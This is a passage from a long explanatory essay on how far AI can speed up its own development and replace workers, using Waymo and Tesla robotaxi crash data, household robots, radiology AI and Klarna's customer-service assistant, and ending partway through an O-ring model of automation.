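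Progress could also come in spurts. If training a model has two equally expensive steps, making one of them a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half. AI is likely to help most with the parts that are cheap to test, so it may help a great deal until those parts make up little of the cost. Some improvements to algorithms have also helped mainly in very large training runs, so better algorithms may eventually be of little use without more chips.

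More capable models bring in money that can buy more chips. This second loop could relieve the shortage, though more slowly than software improves. Local opposition to data centres is also an obstacle, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Companies might also slow the loop deliberately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Restricting one model may not slow the loop much. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the number of processors used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

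### Whether the loop is about to close

Data from inside the companies mostly agree with the finding that the loop is so far too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as nearly flat at 80% success, although success on the longer tasks has risen considerably. The best evidence on the other side is METR's report in November that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report doesn't settle whether the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic has kept adding chips and staff.

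People who expect the loop to close soon reply that past averages are misleading. Cunningham and colleagues agree that e is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the current figure could be higher. Anthropic sees no flattening in its own trends, and its co-founder Jack Clark thinks an AI will more likely than not be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

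Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. It compares decisions made by Claude and by human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the humans' 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But a single decision is easier than a whole project. The agents in the shadow evaluations made many sensible small decisions and still spent days on an approach they should have abandoned.

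AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. METR also thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because it was small and such surveys tend to produce badly calibrated answers. Kirgis and colleagues concede that progress at the leading companies may depend less on open-ended questions than their study assumes. If most progress comes from improving scores on known measures, an agent that fails two times in three can still be very useful, because a test will catch its failures and they waste only computing time.

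Even experts with no commercial stake disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration in AI progress is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as uncertain but plausible enough to prepare for now.

An acceleration in AI research might also produce very uneven AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, useful in the rest of the economy. The loop can run even if only the narrow abilities improve. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier work. AI research could then speed up enormously while an accounts clerk remained hard to replace. However, a system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from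 a few examples and update itself on the job, which would help with almost any kind of work.

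## Driverless taxis and household robots

Machines already drive taxis without anyone approving each action. When the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on research questions spent a few days on a bad experiment, they wasted mostly computing time. A driverless taxi has to act within a second or so, and its mistakes can kill people. In September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 driverless taxis and was selling more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

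### Twenty-five years after 98%

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering. They worked the pedals and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. In 2004 an American military agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant got about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished the course. Google started its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. The first driverless service open to the public began in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Service followed in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale at first, Austin in 2024.

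It took 25 years to get from a car that did 98% of the steering to one with nobody in the driver's seat, partly because serious crashes are so rare that it takes a lot of driving to show that a car avoids them. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If a car drives n million miles without such a crash, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n per million miles. To show at that confidence level that its rate is lower than the human one, a car would have to drive about 14 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) without a serious crash. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles in February 2023, more than two years after it opened its service to the public in Phoenix.

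Unusual situations are a similar problem. A situation that comes up once in ten million miles probably didn't come up in that first million, but at the Waymo fleet's current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it comes up every two or three weeks.

### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes how often they crashed, regardless of who was at fault, and how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

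| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo, miles per crash | People, miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.5 million | 265,000 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 3.4 million | 620,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 90 million | 4.7 million |

Waymo's crash rates are 82% lower than human drivers' in the first two rows and 95% lower in the third. Waymo's percentages imply that the third row is based on only three Waymo crashes, against 58 for human drivers, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

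At these rates, a human driver avoids an injury crash on 99.998% of five-mile trips, and a Waymo car on 99.9997%. If the cars managed only 99%, 500,000 five-mile rides a week would produce 5,000 injury crashes instead of one or two. METR doesn't report time horizons for software agents at 99%. The comparison is a little unfair to the software agents, because a trip without an injury can still be a bad trip, but an average success rate of 80% or 90% is far below what a dangerous job requires.

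Waymo's cars have improved most where a driver has to notice other people and give way. Their injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are down 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Front-to-rear collisions are down only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reviewed the individual crash reports and found that in most crashes the Waymo was following the rules while a human driver broke them.

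### How Waymo estimates what people would have done

Nobody records every human crash, so Waymo has to construct the human figures. It does this in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles that people drove there.
3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.
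4. For injury crashes only, it adjusts for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

The second step counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Counting crashes instead would make a driverless fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

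The fourth step accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. Without this adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and its reduction in those is at least as large.

The choice of benchmark has more effect on the results for individual cities. Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in Los Angeles (0.86) as in the Atlanta area (0.81), yet it reports 65% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 87% fewer around Atlanta. Most of that difference comes from the benchmark, which is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.44 around Atlanta. Waymo's injury rates are more useful than the percentages to a passenger deciding whether to ride.

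Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that study was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper covered 7.1 million miles and found an injury rate 80% below that of human drivers. The mileage has since grown 38-fold and the reduction has hardly changed, so the early results were probably not luck.

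The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The second figure is almost identical to Waymo's own. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied much more from city to city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where they had driven relatively little. The study doesn't use Waymo's method, but it relies on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. Other driverless companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash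 rates. Its president said the present system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this objection. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. But the drivers of those newer cars could still have been drunk or looking at their phones. To judge whether Waymo's cars could replace workers, the right comparison is with professional taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data exist for them.

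*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and since airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%, empty cars can't explain much of the difference.

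The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with people's depends on how many crashes Waymo has had and how far apart the two rates are, not on its share of all driving. Infobae's point that 271 million miles is tiny next to the three trillion Americans drive each year therefore matters less than it seems. Waymo's mileage is too small, however, to support conclusions about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at the national rate Waymo's mileage would have produced only about three, and the company accepts that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes.

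Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon, argues that these aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down minor incidents, embarrassing traffic jams and rare situations that the cars handle badly. The events of November 2026 support his argument.

### School buses, closed lanes and a policeman's hand

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by November 2025. But on 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the update because most of the violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens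 probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around buses and has received no citations since March.

Waymo's cars have also had renewed trouble with closed freeway lanes. The Arizona news report *Data* notes that Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction sites. The cars later returned to freeways, and between 1 October and 9 November they were involved in 11 more incidents with closed lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars. Nobody reported a collision or injury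 in the closed lanes, but Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signaled it to, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of him. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. A human driver would know that the officer's order still applied after losing sight of him. In early November, Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem.

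These incidents don't noticeably affect the rate of injuries per million miles, because such situations are rare and most of the incidents hurt nobody. They still matter because a fault in Waymo's software, unlike one person's decision to drive past a school bus, is in every car that runs it and can cause the same mistake in several cities on one day. Rare faults are also hard to find, and it is hard to confirm that they have been fixed. If something happens once in ten million miles, a few weeks without an incident after an update are very little evidence that the update worked.

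Waymo also keeps unusual situations rare by choosing where it drives, opening one carefully mapped city at a time. Construction sites are difficult partly because the road no longer matches the map. Waymo's crash record covers only ordinary streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it does not show how the cars would perform on a snowy motorway. The cars have Level 4 automation, which means they drive themselves without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but IIHS states that none exists.

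### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can contact a person for more information. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that these staff make recommendations, which the software can accept or reject, but don't drive the cars. The one exception is that a trained employee can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph to clear a lane, though Waymo said it had never used this outside training. These details come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

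The arrangement resembles the payment system that passes its doubtful cases to a clerk, and it works only if the car detects that it needs help. The car at the intersection registered a clear road, so it didn't request any. Remote staff can't help with sudden danger either, because nobody could read and answer a request in the time it takes a child to run into the road. The car has to handle emergencies by itself, and people help with problems that allow it to wait.

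Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its taxis themselves. UA.News, citing the electric-car site Electrek, reports five collisions after a remote operator took over a Tesla taxi. In one, the operator drove onto a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control, so outsiders can't work out how often remote driving leads to a collision.

### Tesla's shorter record

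Tesla, whose taxis rely mainly on cameras, runs a much smaller driverless service than Waymo. It began offering public rides in Austin in its purpose-built Cybercab in late summer 2026. In July, the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By October, it reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

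Human drivers would have had about 12 injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, based on Waymo's human benchmark, so Tesla's zero is a good result. It isn't enough to show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, because at Waymo's crash rate we would expect about two injury crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-eight chance of none. It is almost no evidence about serious injuries, because even human drivers would be expected to have only 0.65 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

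The benchmark is probably too generous to Tesla as well. Its driverless rides are mainly in small areas, at low speeds and off the highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In Tesla's 43 federal crash reports, the median speed before a crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. The 3.11 million miles also exclude any driven with a safety monitor in the car. Tesla has shown it can operate without a driver in easy conditions, but it would need several times as many miles in harder ones to match even Waymo's early evidence.

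### Why household robots are further behind

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly died, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still poor at it. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy because we don't notice most of the work involved.

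Robots also have nothing like the internet to learn from. People have written down an enormous amount of what they know, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces their fingers apply when folding a shirt. Robotics companies have to make such recordings themselves, often by having someone operate the robot's arms for hours. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, used about 400 hours of household recordings from around 100 homes for a model it released in April 2025, along with much more data of other kinds. By comparison, Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles every week.

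Touch is another difficulty. A person washing up feels a wet glass begin to slip and tightens her grip without thinking. Many robots have simple grippers and rely mostly on cameras, which can't see the part of the glass the gripper covers.

Homes are also much less regular than roads. All the streets in a city follow the same traffic code, with painted lanes and standard signs, and Waymo can map them in advance. Families keep their saucepans in different places and may move them from one week to the next.

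Finally, practice is expensive for robots. A programming agent can crash its program a thousand times overnight at almost no cost, but when a robot drops a plate, someone has to clean up and replace it. A confused taxi can usually slow down and stop, but stopping is less helpful to a robot carrying a pan of hot soup down the stairs.

### What robots have managed in tests

The best measured results are for laundry, coffee and tidying. They date from 2025, so current robots may well do better. Physical Intelligence's April 2025 model could put dishes in a sink or make a bed in homes that weren't in its training data, though not always at the first attempt. The company varied the number of homes in the training data and found that with about 100, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. This suggests that a robot doesn't need separate training for every customer.

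In November 2025 the company reported on a newer model that also learned from its own practice and from people's corrections. On the hardest tasks, the extra training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks tested.

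A 90% success rate is useful for laundry, since a person can refold two crumpled shirts out of twenty in a minute. It would be far too low for unloading a dishwasher if each failure meant a broken plate. A 13-hour shift also tests only one task in one place, while housework consists of dozens of tasks in an order that nobody has written down.

Tests of whole chores give lower scores. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by a Stanford group, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household chores that involved moving between rooms and handling several objects. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Because the robots were simulated, they couldn't damage real objects, but they also had no sense of touch.

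A household robot that appears to work on its own in a demonstration may be controlled by a person. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025, a person in a headset controlled everything she saw it do. NEO took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. A person was making the decisions, so poor software can't have been the reason it was so slow. Better AI alone would therefore not have made NEO a good housekeeper, which is one reason progress in language models is a poor guide to when robots will be useful at home.

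### LeCun's teenager

Two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", El Cronista reports. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied the same day in a post that NDTV reprinted in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. He wrote that we still don't have Level 5 driving, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has "billions of hours of training data". He added that we also don't have robots that can come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training.

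One reply on X was that superhuman self-driving cars are already carrying customers. Crash data support this for ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. The teenager in LeCun's example isn't a very good driver after 20 hours of practice, and American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Her 20 hours only qualify her to drive, whereas Waymo's millions of miles have made its cars safer than the average adult driver. LeCun is still right that she can do things no Waymo can, such as drive a rented car through snow in an unfamiliar town or keep following a police officer's instructions after losing sight of him.

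The difficulty here seems to be cognitive rather than physical, so it matters even under the many definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. A computer could turn a steering wheel well enough in 1995, and the Waymo at the intersection had no trouble braking but failed to understand an instruction.

Another user answered that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". LeCun's own figures support this. According to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in nearly 100 terabytes through her eyes, while a typical large language model is trained on about 60 terabytes of text. An eight-year-old therefore has prior training too, and by 17 a child has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours. A 17-year-old already knows that balls roll into roads and that children run after them, so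 she spends most of her 20 hours of driving practice on the pedals, mirrors and rules.

The reply explains why 20 hours are enough for her, but it doesn't remove the gap. A billion hours is more than 10,000 times as long as she has been awake, and very little of that time had to do with driving. LeCun would presumably accept the point about prior learning, because it is close to his own theory. In a speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he argued that machines should learn how the world works the way babies do. He has founded a company to build AI that does this, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that present methods are a dead end. Moravec's explanation suggests that evolution also gave the teenager a brain suited to this kind of learning.

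LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers is a good argument that machines learn inefficiently, but a weaker one about what they can do once they have learned. Waymo needed many years and millions of miles, but it can copy the result into every new car, while each teenager has to start from scratch. For a job like taxi driving, which is much the same across a city, a company can afford to train a system very slowly because it only has to do so once. A household robot has far less data to learn from and a different kitchen in every home, so it would benefit much more from learning as quickly as a teenager does.

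## Radiologists and customer-service agents

A driverless taxi can replace a taxi driver because driving is nearly the whole job. Hospitals still can't fill their vacancies for radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, even though they have plenty of software that finds disease in those images. Many people had expected AI to replace radiologists because computers are well suited to finding patterns in pictures. Customer-service agents looked just as replaceable, and machines have taken over much more of their work.

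### Hinton's forecast

On 24 November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because neural networks would obviously do better within five years. In the version on the forum page *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he adds that it might take ten years, a period that ended in November 2026. In *Should I have become a radiologist?*, Kawthalkar recalls hearing the prediction as a third-year trainee and ignoring it.

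The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software could learn to diagnose from images, but his advice that hospitals stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, which he had no special reason to know.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now says AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. Even his narrower claim about image analysis has only partly come true.

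### What the approved systems do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared at least 1,059 radiology devices that use AI. Only three of them had a registered clinical trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Clearance usually means that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a much weaker claim than saying it helps patients.

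Most of these systems check one kind of image for one problem, such as a chest scan for a broken rib. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that about 60% of them check for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. To cover an ordinary day's work with this software, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs and choose the right one each time. If a patient with a suspected broken rib has a tumour, the rib program won't find it.

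Newer systems do a wider range of work. SimonMed, a chain of American imaging centres, announced in December 2026 that it was installing software that checks abdominal scans for 26 findings and moves urgent cases up the queue. In June the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that draft reports on chest X-rays (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). This status is meant to get a product to patients sooner, but it isn't approval, and a radiologist would still review every draft.

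Sorting the queue can help patients even if it replaces nobody. SimonMed (2026) says that its average time to report an X-ray with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours after it introduced such a system. But reporting also got faster for X-rays without fractures. Moving some scans up a queue can't speed up the rest, so something else must have improved too.

### The same software in another hospital

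A system's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test it on images from a different hospital. Scanners differ, and developers tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Testing often misses these problems. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital.

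SimonMed measured the problem with a model that had learned to write reports from more than five million X-rays of other patients. On SimonMed's own patients, the model found 62.6% of lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancer. After further training on about 150,000 of the company's X-rays, it found 80.8%, with a modest increase in false alarms. Local training clearly works, but a hospital has to do it and then check the results, so it can't simply buy a program and dismiss its radiologists.

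The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds similar variation in breast screening. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, software rates the one with cancer as more suspicious about 89% of the time on average, but in a new screening programme the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

Having a doctor check the software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. By 2010 American clinics were using an earlier generation of detection software on about 74% of mammograms. A study found that clinics that had adopted it did 20% more biopsies but didn't detect more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while specialists without them found 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer. Software has improved greatly since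 then, but people probably haven't become much better at staying alert when software searches the images for them.

### Screening with fewer doctors, or none

The strongest recent evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but software sent only the high-risk ones to a second radiologist and marked suspicious areas, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. An earlier analysis found that this reduced reading work by 44%. HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and that 12% fewer cancers appeared between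 screenings. The last result matters most because it suggests that the software helped find dangerous cancers earlier.

In a Spanish trial called AITIC (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), software assessed mammograms from 31,301 women and classified the low-risk ones, which were the majority, as normal with no human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per thousand women, or about 31 more cancers in the whole trial. The extra detections must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, since no cancer could be detected in those the software classified as normal.

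Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this method also called back almost 15% more women for further tests, and that was more than the trial's design allowed. Two radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way for comparison, so no woman depended on the software alone. AITIC is good evidence that software could safely clear many scans by itself, but it didn't test a clinic that let software do so. The ten-year review concluded that nobody had produced the evidence to justify autonomous replacement. It covered work published up to 2025, so it left AITIC out, though one trial of this kind probably wouldn't have changed its conclusion.

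Regulators have allowed a few systems to work without a doctor. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes ChestLink, which got European clearance for chest X-rays in 2022. In the United States, IDx-DR checks eye photographs for diabetic damage. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject poor photographs and send those patients to a specialist. Like the payment system that passes doubtful cases to a clerk, IDx-DR can work alone because its makers restricted it to cases it can handle.

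### The rest of a radiologist's job

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, changed how technicians carried them out, taught trainees and discussed results with other doctors. Mousa sees this as one reason better software hasn't replaced them. But the figure is old and covers only hospital staff. One reader replied that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images.

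If software read every image instantly, a radiologist who spends 36% of her time reading images could handle about 1.6 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64), and one who spends 80% could handle five times as many. Either gain could eliminate a lot of jobs if the number of scans stayed the same.

The amount of imaging grew the last time radiologists became much faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. In the United States, where hospitals were making the same change, imaging per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors ordered more scans when they could get them back quickly.

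Demand for radiologists is still high, and the profession did not collapse when Hinton predicted it would. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, vacancy rates were the highest ever, and average pay was $520,000, more than 48% above its 2015 level. Prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was nearer 10%. A study from the American College of Radiology projects that the workforce will keep growing until 2055, according to OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, though a thirty-year projection can't account for software that nobody has written yet.

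Gans thinks this should reassure other workers, because if a job so obviously at risk has survived, safer ones should too. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, disagrees because the law forbids patients to use AI in place of a radiologist. Such a law can preserve a job even if machines do it perfectly, so the job's survival is weak evidence about jobs without that protection. This seems right, but AI's loss of accuracy in new hospitals shows that the law isn't the only obstacle.

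The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), knows of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet their numbers are growing, so he suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. A radiologist commenting at Works in Progress says that the tools are nowhere near able to do complex, big-picture diagnosis. Both may be right, because researchers write benchmarks for tasks they can define, and it is hard to write one for working out what is wrong with a patient when nobody knows what to look for.

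### Klarna's 700 agents

Customer service is a fairer test than radiology of what AI can replace, because companies don't need a doctor's signature to let software answer their customers. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has made the most publicised attempt. It stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. Later in 2024 it reported that its staff had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 over the previous year, and chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000, according to Finextra's *Klarna rethinks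 AI customer service push*.

The figure of 700 is believable only if the chats were easy, because it works out to about 3,300 chats per agent per month, or one every three minutes of the working day.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, and that this had led to "lower quality". The company began recruiting people again so customers could always reach a person. The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*, though many headlines said the experiment had failed. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the recruits would log in from home, in an arrangement like Uber's. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the "few thousand" agents Klarna employed through other companies.

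If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but did only about a fifth of the work (700 agents' worth out of 3,700). This comparison is rough, because the figures are a year apart and some of the agents may not have answered chats at all. Still, it suggests that the remaining third of the chats took far more work each.

By early 2026 Klarna was claiming that its AI assistant did the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Siemiatkowski said in February that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the assistant, CX Foundation (2026) reports. The company had used fewer outside agents and hadn't replaced people who left. His claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because it wouldn't count outside agents who lost work. He also said that AI would never fully replace people in customer service, and he has described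 human help as a "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive. His long-term plan is still to have fewer staff and less outsourcing.

Klarna has automated the easy customer questions and kept people to answer the hard ones. Keeping people available seems sensible, because GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of the simulated airline requests in the τ-bench benchmark.

Content moderation is a clearer case of machines taking over a task and keeping it. At Meta, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. Each decision is small and largely independent of the others, and Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake. These are percentages of decisions, not jobs, and no company could have hired enough people to look at every post, so human moderators never did much of this work. People still make the remaining decisions, which are presumably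 harder on average.

### Why automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because of a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of work after the seal. In his theory, one bad step ruins everything else. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI, and Imas explains their model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

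A job consists of n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities, so a zero on any task makes the output zero. A worker has h hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of each is a × the hours she spends on it, where a is her productivity. If software takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ, she divides her hours among the rest:

Output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a customer-service agent handles serious complaints. She has to find out what happened, check the account, decide on a remedy and explain it to the customer. She spends two hours of an eight-hour day on each task and does each at a quality we can set to 1. Her output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over checking accounts, at a slightly lower quality of 0.8. She now has 2 hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three tasks, which raises their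 quality to 1.33, and output rises to 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9.

| Tasks automated | Her hours per remaining task | Output if θ = 0.8 | Output if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.05 | 4.00 |
| 4 | none | 0.41 | 1.00 |

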